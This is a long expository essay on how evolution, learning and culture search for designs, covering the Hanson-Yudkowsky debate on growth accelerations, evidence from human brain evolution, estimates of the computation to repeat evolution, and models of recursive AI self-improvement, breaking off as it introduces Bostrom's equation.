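In a stable environment a stored response is nearly always right, so selection favours storing it. If the environment changes over hundreds of generations, selection can usually replace the stored response in time. If the same few conditions recur every few dozen generations, a gene that mutates easily may be enough, as Kumawat and colleagues found. Selection favours learning when conditions change from one generation to the next but stay constant long enough within a lifetime for an animal to use what it has learned.

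The number of possible situations also matters. Twenty yes-or-no features of the surroundings can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and storing even a one-bit response to each would take over a million bits. A learner needs only a procedure for trying responses and a test of whether they worked. The test has to come first, as Hinton and Nowlan point out, because an organism that cannot recognise success gains nothing from further trials. Hunger and pain are such tests, and they had to evolve by natural selection.

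However, rapid change can also favour simpler organisms. In the model of *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025), complex classes of organism always include the best response to a new environment, but selection takes time to make that response common. If the environment changes again before then, simpler classes win.

Similar reasoning has led to a dispute over artificial neural networks. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters to reduce its errors. Hubinger and his colleagues argued in 2019 that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that a procedure for finding good actions can be far more compact than a list of them. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that a network has a fixed budget of computation and memory for each output, and that good rules of thumb could make better use of it than search. It allows exceptions for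 tasks with few regularities, such as randomised mazes. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "search", which Wentworth applies to any general problem-solving method and the essay applies only to comparing many candidates before choosing one. The argument about resources is a good one under the narrower meaning, but the essay acknowledges that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings.

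Learning has a further drawback for animals, because each generation has to repeat it. Yudkowsky notes that what a cat has learned disappears when the cat dies, and he thinks this is why brains had little cumulative effect compared with evolution for most of the history of life. The Baldwin effect preserves some of the benefit of learning, but only over many generations and only for problems that stay the same.

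## Brains, culture and the epochs of history

A cat that learns to open a door searches by trial and error, using senses, paws and a memory that natural selection produced by a much slower search. The psychologist Donald Campbell based a theory of knowledge on searches nested in this way. He coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of that name.

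Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, summarises Campbell's theory in three ideas. First, at the lowest level, new trials are blind, made without foreknowledge of which will succeed, and selection keeps the good ones. Second, knowledge gained this way can be used as a "vicarious selector" to test later trials before they are carried out in the world. Third, these selectors form a hierarchy, because they can themselves vary and be selected.

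Rats, for example, spit out many bitter poisons in time to avoid harm, because natural selection favoured ancestors that disliked the taste. If a pleasant-tasting food makes a rat ill, the rat learns to avoid that too. Illness therefore selects among the rat's learned tastes, and natural selection favoured rats that felt ill after eating poison. *Variations in Variation and Selection* describes models that extend the idea to vision, sonar and radar, and to science, though these are more disputed.

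Campbell also claimed that blind variation and selective retention underlie all genuine increases in knowledge. *Without Miracles* considers the charge that this is a tautology, since people can't know in advance what they have yet to discover, and replies that the claim can be put in a form that evidence could refute. But the claim requires only that trials occur, whatever their number. It covers both an engineer who tests three bridges and a bacterial population in which selection acts on three billion mutants, and Yudkowsky's account depends on the difference between them.

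### Dennett's four creatures

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) proposes a simpler hierarchy that sorts creatures by how they carry out their trials. He calls the scheme outrageously oversimplified.

| Creature | How it carries out trials | Example of a trial it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Offspring with fixed designs live or die | A lineage of snails can try a thinner shell, though the snail that has it may die |
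| Skinnerian | The individual acts and repeats what brings a reward | Which berries taste good, if none is deadly |
| Popperian | The individual imagines acting | Whether a thin branch would bear its weight |
| Gregorian | The individual also uses tools and words from others | Whether a mushroom is edible, by checking a guidebook |

The last three names refer to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory. A Skinnerian creature survives only if none of its early errors is fatal. A Popperian creature discards bad actions before trying them, which in Popper's words "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Its brain must hold a lot of information about the world, but not a replica of it, since an imaginary stove doesn't have to be hot. Gregorian creatures also benefit from other people's designs. Scissors make people more capable, even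 people who could never have invented them. Dennett follows Gregory in treating words as tools of the same kind.

The scheme does not explain how evolution got from one kind of creature to the next. Dennett (2019) admitted this in a reply to Clatterbuck, who had objected that adjusting existing traits doesn't obviously produce behaviour that closely related species lack.

### Do brains run natural selection?

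Selection is an attractive explanation of intelligence because it doesn't assume an intelligent agent inside the head. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett (1974) took natural selection as the model for such explanations. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* describes a similar proposal by the psychologist David Rosenbaum, in which neural systems compete and cooperate with nobody in charge. But things can compete without reproducing, so the competition in brains might only resemble natural selection.

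Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, conclude that most theories of "neural Darwinism" describe only a resemblance. They distinguish two meanings of selection. In the broad meaning, which George Price formalised, the amounts of different things change in a way that depends on one of their properties. If z is the property and w is how much each thing grows, then:

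average w × change in average z = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance, cov(w, z), measures how far growth and the property vary together. The last term covers changes in the things themselves. Suppose two groups of neurons are equally active, and only the first responds to a certain sound, so z is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If hearing the sound doubles the first group's activity and leaves the second unchanged, the covariance is 0.25 and the average of w is 1.5. Dividing the covariance by this average gives the increase in the responsive group's share of the activity, which is one sixth, from a half to two thirds. Price's equation describes this change exactly, although neither group has copied itself.

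Gerald Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection works in the same way, by strengthening the connections in groups that respond well. The narrower meaning applies only to replicators, and Edelman's groups do not multiply, so Fernando and colleagues call his theory selectionist but not Darwinian. Similar mathematics does not make a process Darwinian. Fernando and colleagues showed that one common rule for strengthening connections has nearly the same form as Eigen's equation for replicating molecules, but nothing replicates when a computer solves that equation.

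The difference affects how well a brain could search. Strengthening works well when the best candidates are already present, but some spaces are too large for that. For example, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins made of 100 amino acids, so any real collection contains almost none of them. In such a space, it helps to replace failed candidates with altered copies of successful ones. Fernando and colleagues cite simulations in which 10,000 RNA molecules typically found a target within about 100 generations of mutation and selection.

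Fernando and colleagues think brains may face similarly large spaces, and they have modelled ways for groups of neurons to copy patterns of connection or activity. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) presents a later model of this kind. The models show how such copying could work, but Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that finding replicators in real brains remains a challenge.

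In the dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a believer in brains attributes their speed to abstraction, which lets them learn about many candidates by testing a few. A builder who sees a plank break under a child can reject all thinner planks of the same wood without testing them. Natural selection, by contrast, has to produce an organism for each trial.

### Generality and accumulation

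Animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before any of them built machines. Yudkowsky explains this with two tests for a major optimiser, generality and accumulation. It must produce a wide range of designs, as natural selection does, and its later designs must build on earlier ones and become more complex.

Dennett describes an experiment in which beavers heard recordings of running water and plastered the loudspeakers with mud. This response normally helps maintain a dam, but it doesn't require the beaver to understand dams. Young beavers inherit much the same routine, so their dams improve mostly through genetic evolution.

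Some wild chimpanzee groups fish for termites with sticks they have prepared, while others live near termites and leave them alone, so the skill appears to be a local tradition. A chimpanzee can therefore benefit from another's discovery. But the sticks are still simple, which suggests that few improvements accumulate.

A literate human group passes both tests because its members can design boats, drains and calendars, and can start from the written plans of people they never met. Yudkowsky compares lasting, accurate information storage to DNA, because both reduce copying errors. Designs can also accumulate without writing. People without writing made kayaks and bows, and they could notice a mistake in copying a kayak because it would soon cause a leak.

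The believer's opponent in *Surprised by Brains* says that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer suggests several reasons why a small difference in brains might matter more than that, without choosing between them. In a simple model of how this could happen, each generation keeps a fraction r of what the last one knew and adds a fixed amount a, so knowledge levels off at a/(1 − r). A species that keeps half its knowledge levels off at twice what one generation adds, while one that keeps 99% levels off at 100 times that amount. The model does not explain why humans keep more.

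### The wheel experiment

As culture accumulates, a group can also develop technology that none of its members fully understands. Some researchers credit human technology mainly to our ability to reason about causes. Others argue that tools such as bows improved through many small changes, which people kept because they worked.

Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested the second view in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Two properties determined how long the wheel took to reach the end. It spun up more easily when its weights were near the axle, and it accelerated faster at first when its centre of mass started in the right place off the axle.

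Fourteen chains of five French university students tried to make the wheel faster. Each student had five attempts. All but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their results. Students earned more if the next student did well. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students and the maximum. Understanding did not improve, as the average score on the prediction test was 4.60 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

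In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at a similar rate. Only six of the 56 inherited theories covered both properties. Students who inherited a theory about one property understood that property better and the other worse, and they explored fewer kinds of wheel.

The experiment shows that a group can improve a device without understanding it any better, but it does not show that understanding is useless. The students had helpful intuitions from the start, since they did not place the weights at random. Their theories came from a few attempts, whereas an engineer who knew mechanics could calculate the best arrangement. Still, culture can evidently improve designs much as natural selection does, so Yudkowsky cannot attribute all of culture's power to abstraction.

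### Hanson's test of the historical claim

If changes in the search process explain the large accelerations in history, Yudkowsky's categories should help to predict how large each acceleration was. Hanson (2008), in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, reads him as ranking innovations by their effect on growth, from largest to smallest:

1. A new dominant optimisation process, such as natural selection, brains with culture, or an AI that can redesign itself completely.
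2. Improvements to how such a process searches, such as cells, sex, writing and science.
3. Object-level innovations that open the way to others.

Hanson agreed that changes in the search matter. Earlier in 2008 he had argued that innovations that changed how fast other innovations accumulate had by far the greatest effect. But he doubted that Yudkowsky's levels predict how much growth speeds up.

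Hanson's first test uses the fossil record. One source lists its main events as the appearance of cells, filamentous bacteria, single-celled eukaryotes, sexual eukaryotes and many-celled animals. Hanson places perhaps two of these on the second level and none on the first, and finds the start of human culture far less noticeable in the record. This is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because the fossil record is poor. One reader replied that the large animals of North America disappeared at roughly the time humans arrived, and another that older rocks contain no artefacts such as pottery or particle colliders.

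The second test uses economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) estimated world output over two million years, mainly from population. He found that a few periods of steady exponential growth fitted the estimates well. The table shows his preferred model, with the growth of the largest animal brains added for comparison.

| What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above |
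|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| World output, hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| World output, farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| World output, industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

World output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, because in the model the change to industry was still under way. On these figures, the arrival of humans sped up growth by about as much as farming or industry did. Hanson thinks Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the speed-up from humans should have been much larger.

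Hanson also disputes the causes. Few early farmers could write, and he thinks writing did little for farming. In his view, people gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live off the land near one place. He thinks the key to industry was a network of science-like specialists rather than scientific thinking, which had appeared in many earlier societies. He found weak support for this in the number of scientific journals, which had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

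Hanson's explanations fit Yudkowsky's categories but undermine the ranking. In Hanson's account, farming came from accumulating object-level knowledge, while a network of specialists changed how people searched. If both sped up growth by similar amounts, we can't tell from the size of an acceleration whether the search changed. This still allows a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim, that changes in the search are one of several causes of large accelerations.

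### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky replied that he had never held the ranking. *Life's Story Continues* explains speed by slope (the quality of nearby designs), resources and efficiency. Because the search process rarely changes, Yudkowsky expects most of the historical record to reflect innovations, some of them enormous, that opened the way to others. In the collected debate, he and Hanson also disagree about which events to compare, and Yudkowsky objects that farming "sets too low a standard". He bases his forecast instead on how much history accelerated while the search process rarely changed, and he expects far more from a process that can keep improving its own search.

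This reply protects the account from Hanson's test by making it very hard to refute. A burst of invention could mean that good designs lay close together, and a long stagnation could mean that they lay far apart. The three factors can therefore fit any historical pattern unless someone can measure them independently. The quality of nearby designs is the hardest to measure, because historians would usually have to infer it from the speed of invention it is supposed to explain.

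Yudkowsky's guess about extra trials is easier to test in a laboratory than in human history, because nobody can repeat the origin of farming with a hundred times as many people. If the guess is right, the speed of evolution at any moment should rise with the logarithm of population size, until the population has explored all the nearby designs. Researchers could grow the same strain of bacteria in populations of ten thousand, a million and a hundred million. Each hundredfold increase should then raise the speed of adaptation by about the same amount. If the speed rose a hundredfold each time, the guess would be wrong.

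### What the growth figures measure

Hanson's figures measure realised capability through population and resource use. For most of history this is a reasonable guide to technology, because better techniques mainly supported more people at subsistence level. But population can also double when people carry the same tools into an empty continent, and a brilliant design may take centuries to affect output. A measure of how improbable people's designs had become would not rise in the first case, and in the second it would rise before output did.

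The speed-up figure for the arrival of humans is the least reliable of the three because it compares the growth of brains with the growth of output, which Hanson himself says are not directly comparable. Without that figure, the data are not enough to tell whether the first humans were a larger change than farming, as Yudkowsky believes, or about the same size.

The growth rate for hunting depends on very little evidence. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson used only two population estimates, of about ten thousand people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or about 220,000 years per doubling, which is almost exactly the rate in his model. A large error in either estimate would therefore change the speed-up he calculates for farming.

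Economic growth may have accelerated continuously rather than passed through separate periods of steady growth. Open Philanthropy describes growth that, on average, became faster as the economy became larger. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the approximate lengths of successive doublings of economic output since the year 0 as 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, followed by a slowdown after 1975. Hanson's two models missed the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best continuously accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But his models had more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier.

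A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had published his own model, thought the data were so poor that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal argument. Archaeological evidence also raises doubts about sudden transitions. *Testing My Growth Model* quotes a report that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained many objects typical of much later sites. According to the report, many archaeologists now attribute apparent revolutions to gaps in the archaeological record or to changing conditions.

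The same uncertainty affects forecasts. Hanson calculated that if another transition sped up growth as much as the earlier ones, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. In a later version of the paper (Hanson, 2000), he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" that a new period of very fast growth might begin within a century. He meant the estimate to apply whatever innovation came next, but Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving AI would be unlike the innovations in Hanson's data. Only the transitions to farming and industry allow a comparison of output before and after, and two cases are too few to show how large a third would be.

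## What human evolution shows about returns on intelligence

To judge how hard it is to improve a mind, Yudkowsky looked at the period when human brains were changing, because people went through the transitions to farming and industry with much the same brains. If each further gain in intelligence takes far more search than the last, an AI that improves its own design should soon stall. But if natural selection, which has no foresight, kept making gains at a steady pace, engineers might do so too.

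The argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* comes down to three premises:

1. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, with no change in the search as basic as sex.
2. Intelligence on the human line did not grow more slowly as it increased.
3. Engineers should find no stretch of the road harder than natural selection did.

Yudkowsky infers from the first two premises that evolution did not need exponentially more search for each further step in intelligence. Exponential growth would mean that every equal step multiplies the search needed by some fixed factor, such as ten. The third premise extends the conclusion to AI.

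### Fossil brains

Yudkowsky compares the 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* with the 1.8 million years from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If the second step had needed ten times as much search as the first, it should have taken 32 million years. Current dates change the intervals but not this point. The oldest *Australopithecus* fossils are about 4.2 million years old, the oldest of *Homo erectus* about 2 million, and the oldest usually assigned to *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, which makes the intervals roughly 2.2 and 1.7 million years.

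The table gives approximate figures for brain volume. Individuals within each species varied widely.

| Species | Approximate dates | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Living | 400 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo erectus* | 2 million to 110,000 years ago | 550 (some early skulls) to 1,250 (some late ones) |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,450 |
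| *Homo naledi* | 335,000 to 236,000 years ago | 465 to 610 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 60,000 years ago | 420 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to the present | 1,350 |

Brain volume roughly tripled in the human lineage, and Yudkowsky describes its growth as linear or somewhat faster than linear. But volume is a poor guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, yet excavators found stone tools in the same cave. Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than living people, and elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours. Larger bodies tend to have larger brains, and a skull does not preserve the number of neurons or their connections. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition may affect both.

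Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, the change would probably have taken much less time. He takes the growth of the brain as evidence that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. The human brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour the smaller brain, and the saved energy would go to, say, the immune system. Instead, brains grew, much as more efficient lamps can increase total spending on light, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. The inference is reasonable, but as Yudkowsky says, it gives almost no idea of the size of the return.

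He also argues that the growth in brain volume counts against models in which steady gains in ability always require exponentially more hardware. That growth rules out only steep versions of such models. If humans are two equal steps above chimpanzees and each step doubles the brain, brain size grows exponentially with ability, but the total increase is only fourfold. Nobody has a scale for counting the steps. We can rank *Homo erectus* between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*, but we can't tell from the ranking how far apart they are, so it isn't enough to support premise 2.

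A longer comparison supports the premise better. Nervous systems are at least 560 million years old, and the 4.2 million years since the first *Australopithecus* are less than 1% of that. If each equal step in intelligence required a tenfold increase in cumulative search, this period would have added only about 0.3% of a step. The difference between *Australopithecus* and modern humans seems much larger than that on any sensible scale.

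### Stronger selection on brains

The longer comparison assumes that a year of selection did as much for brains recently as in the distant past. Yudkowsky grants that this is almost certainly false, since competition between early humans depended increasingly on brains, unlike competition between scorpions, which may depend on armour. He considers the possibility that selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*. The last 1.8 million years would then be equivalent to 1.8 billion years of earlier selection, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and returns could have fallen steeply without any sign of it in the dates.

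One of his replies is that complex adaptations take time to evolve, however strong selection is. A mutation that helps only in combination with another cannot spread far until the other is common, and a third that depends on both cannot spread far until both are common. The human brain has had only a few hundred thousand generations to change and, as one would expect, it looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with a bigger prefrontal cortex rather than a new organ.

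His other reply uses two approximations from population genetics. For a mutation with a fitness advantage s in a population of N:

chance of spreading to the whole population ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, which takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.1%, the chance is 0.2% and the time is about 26,000 generations, or over half a million years at 20 years per generation. So if improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller advantages, evolution should have slowed down sharply.

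However, these formulas concern fitness, not intelligence. Mutations could keep spreading even as each added less intelligence, if rivalry made small gains in intelligence worth more and more offspring. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen through runaway sexual selection, in which everyone prefers the slightly cleverer mate. It could also happen in contests for status or food. The evidence therefore makes an extreme fall in returns unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

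He adds that if returns had fallen steeply, other species should have caught up. Many species are poisonous and none dominates by having far better poison, whereas only one species has advanced technology. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Neanderthals did come close, and the first species to develop technology may wipe out its rivals or occupy their niche before they can catch up.

### A change of target

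In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) explains the human jump differently. He argues that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could go unused for millions of years. Individuals also gained little from passing on knowledge, even if their group gained a great deal. Once selection began to reward these abilities, they could improve quickly. AI developers aim for usefulness throughout, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to grow more smoothly.

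Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in writing. Yudkowsky agreed that growth in generality should look somewhat different when developers aim for it. But he argued that evolution selected humans for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, not for building nuclear power stations, and the resulting brains still turned out general enough for nuclear physics. Since relatively few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, he concluded that a small change in design can open up many abilities at once. In his view this is a fact about possible minds, and AI developers may encounter it too.

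Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, doubts that developers will always notice simple, powerful changes. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type, the perceptron. Ngo suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted its value to chimpanzees. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

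A reader in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objected that Christiano's argument does not require evolution to be a poor searcher. A student who spends years on physics and then quickly learns abstract algebra shows a sudden jump in algebra, but only because algebra was not the aim before. The reader and Ngo also considered an experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. The reader expected much smoother progress than in human history, while Ngo leaned slightly towards a similar jump.

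If Christiano is right, the human case is poor evidence that AI will improve abruptly. But his argument does not revive the idea that getting from ape to human intelligence required exponentially more selection, since a few million years were enough once selection rewarded the relevant abilities. It does raise the possibility that early humans benefited from easy improvements that earlier selection had left unused, and that later gains are harder.

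### A gain that comes only once

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, attributes the jump to the start of cultural transmission. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he criticises the idea that AI will suddenly gain abilities as humans did. He assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. What most animals learn is lost when they die, but if human culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates the equivalent of about 100,000 updates in the time natural selection makes one.

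On this view, brains improved smoothly, but this had little effect on the world until people could pass on what they learned. Technology then advanced rapidly because an unusual bottleneck had been removed. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers already spend most of their computation on training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones briefly and deleting them. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old computation would add relatively little. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly if it began to contribute to AI research, though by a different mechanism.

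Pope's figure of 100,000 is only illustrative, because the two kinds of update are not equivalent. A generation of selection acts on thousands of genomes at once, while much of a child's learning repeats what its parents already knew. On his figures, the bottleneck also remains largely in place, since a culture that preserves one part in 10,000 loses 99.99% of what people learn. Minds that could copy their knowledge directly might therefore make another large gain.

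It is also unclear why humans, and not chimpanzees, began to accumulate so much culture. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that human genes have since evolved for about ten thousand generations in conditions that culture shaped. Human children absorb knowledge unusually well, for example, but this may be a result of culture rather than its original cause. The start of culture may have depended on the brain improvements that Pope treats as unremarkable.

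Individual ability also matters. Yudkowsky cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who had much the same culture and brain size as his colleagues but was far more productive. This example shows that differences between brains can have large effects, but not how much search it takes to produce such differences. Pope's argument doesn't contradict premise 2, since he accepts that brains improved smoothly. But it means we can't use the growth of human technology to measure how much brains improved.

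### Evolution and engineers

Yudkowsky bases the third premise on the advantages of foresight. Evolution has rarely produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is of little use, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel and then build it. Yudkowsky therefore expects engineers to need less effort than natural selection at every stage, although selection has a very long head start.

Suppose engineers take 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky would be astonished if they needed another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*, since evolution covered the second stretch in a small fraction of the time it took to reach *Homo erectus*. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. He concedes that engineers could find both stretches easier than evolution did and still need as long for the second as for the first, but he considers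 this unlikely without specific evidence.

However, AI has not followed evolution's route. In 2021 Yudkowsky noted that the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing system MuZero beat chimpanzees at many tasks without being as deeply general as chimpanzees are. If an AI can write essays without first becoming like a mouse or an ape, the timing of changes in the fossil record is little help in predicting how long its next improvement will take. Engineers don't find everything easier, either. In 2013 Yudkowsky acknowledged that they had not yet built a fully self-replicating system, though life on Earth began with one.

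### Observers and their planets

Even a correct account of human evolution might mislead us about how hard intelligence is to evolve. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares a scenario in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where intelligence didn't evolve have no observers.

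Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if someone had drawn them at random from all observers of a relevant kind. If the relevant observers are civilisations that evolved, our existence isn't evidence for either scenario over the other. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that our existence favours hypotheses with more observers. If the two scenarios seemed equally likely at first, SIA would make the easy one about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, whatever biologists discovered. Some philosophers object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. SIA also gives a probability of 1 to a world with infinitely many observers like us, if we gave it any chance beforehand.

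Humans could not be here to study evolution unless their own ancestors had taken every step that human intelligence requires. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for the same steps in other animals, which did not have to take them. Humans last shared an ancestor with elephants about 100 million years ago, with crows about 300 million years ago and with octopuses at least 560 million years ago. The last of these ancestors was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system, yet all these lineages evolved complex learning, memory and tool use. This makes it unlikely that such abilities require extraordinary luck once a simple nervous system exists.

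Convergent evolution only partly avoids the problem, because all these animals share the same planet and the same early neurons. Eyes, for instance, evolved in many lineages, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. In his slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from a clever animal to a human is hard, or our distant ancestor was lucky enough to have a brain design that was easy to extend.

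Timing provides further evidence. A hard step is one that would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. Hanson compares such steps to locks that a person must open by trial and error within an hour. Among the few people who succeed, a lock that normally takes 100 hours takes about as long as one that normally takes ten, because only lucky attempts finish in time. The times can therefore help us estimate how many hard locks there were, but not how hard each one was.

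If a planet needs n hard steps, its chance of completing them by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that produce intelligence within a habitable period T, the share that have done so by time t is therefore:

(t/T)ⁿ

Human intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, out of a possible 5.6 billion. If it required seven hard steps, about a fifth of the planets that succeeded would have done so as early as Earth did. With 20 steps the share would be about 1%, and with 100 about three in ten billion. Evolution is therefore unlikely to have needed dozens of hard steps in a row.

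Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky considers the period since *Australopithecus* too short for even one to have plausibly occurred. His conclusion depends on when the step first became possible. If it required an ancestor like *Australopithecus*, success within a few million years would be very unlikely, because with seven hard steps the chance of a gap under six million years is less than 1%. But if many clever animals had been able to take the step for tens of millions of years, it could be hard and one of them could still have taken it recently.

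### Pricing the search

Engineers could in principle repeat evolution's search on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take by counting neurons. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for other animals and assumed a billion years of evolution. Simulating one neuron for one second might take from about one operation in a very abstract model to about 10¹⁰ in a detailed one.

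They calculated that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to complete the whole simulation in a year. Their inputs actually give a low end of about 10³⁴, a thousand times the published figure. The fastest computer at the time could perform 10¹⁶, and they expected that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

The search could need much less computation. Evolution was an inefficient search for intelligence because it also selected for disease resistance and other unrelated traits, and it repeatedly produced lethal mutations. Engineers could also test candidates in simple, purpose-built environments. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such savings would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But their estimate excludes the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. It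 also assumes that evolution on one planet is enough to produce intelligence. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a million, a reliable search would need roughly a million times as much computation.

Ajeya Cotra later estimated, in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, that all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations in total. Shulman and Bostrom's published range, converted from rates to totals, runs from about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹, so Cotra's figure lies towards the lower end. She gave this "evolution anchor" a weight of only 10% in her forecast, and relied more on comparisons with the computation of a single human brain.

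Cotra has since changed her forecast for other reasons. In 2022 she moved her median date for AI that would transform the economy from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think training methods that use less computation might be enough. The largest training runs of the mid-2020s used roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, at least 14 orders of magnitude below her evolution anchor, and produced models that match or beat people at many intellectual tasks. The anchor now looks far too high as an estimate of the computation engineers need to produce such abilities. But these models learned from text that human brains and cultures had already produced, so their training does not show how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search from the beginning.

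## Recursive self-improvement and the conditions for an intelligence explosion

How fast an AI could improve itself is a separate question from how much search it takes to produce the first capable one. Yudkowsky expects such an AI to differ from every earlier searcher because it could change every part of its own search process, whereas humans still make discoveries with unaltered brains. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, did not automatically start thinking by that rule. An AI that understood its own design could build such a rule into itself and use it in the next round of design.

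### Folding the graph

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes recursive self-improvement with a graph that plots a search's output against the total effort put into it, instead of against time. Within each past epoch, the searcher stayed the same, so effort accumulated at a roughly steady rate. When an AI improves itself, the search produces a better searcher, so each gain increases the effort put into further search. Yudkowsky calls this folding the graph in on itself.

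A simple equation expresses the idea. Let C be the total effort so far and f(C) the ability it has produced. An unchanging searcher adds to C at a constant rate, but an AI that does its own research adds to C at a rate that depends on its ability:

dC/dt = f(C)

This gives feedback whenever more effort produces more ability, but it leads to an explosion only for some curves. Suppose that C starts at 1 and that ability is the square root of C, so doubling ability takes four times the total effort. An unchanging searcher that adds one unit of effort a year reaches an ability of 2 after 3 years, 3 after 8 years and 4 after 15. The self-improving AI reaches the same levels after 2, 4 and 6 years. Feedback makes its growth steady instead of slowing, but does not cause an explosion. If ability were the square of C instead, the AI's ability would go to infinity at the end of the first year.

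Self-improvement can also stop producing gains. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second, and no faster after a few more rounds. The faster version does the same job sooner but doesn't find new ways to save time. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that get better at getting better. An AI could meet that definition by designing a faster kind of memory, but not by buying more memory.

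### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known model of this feedback in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

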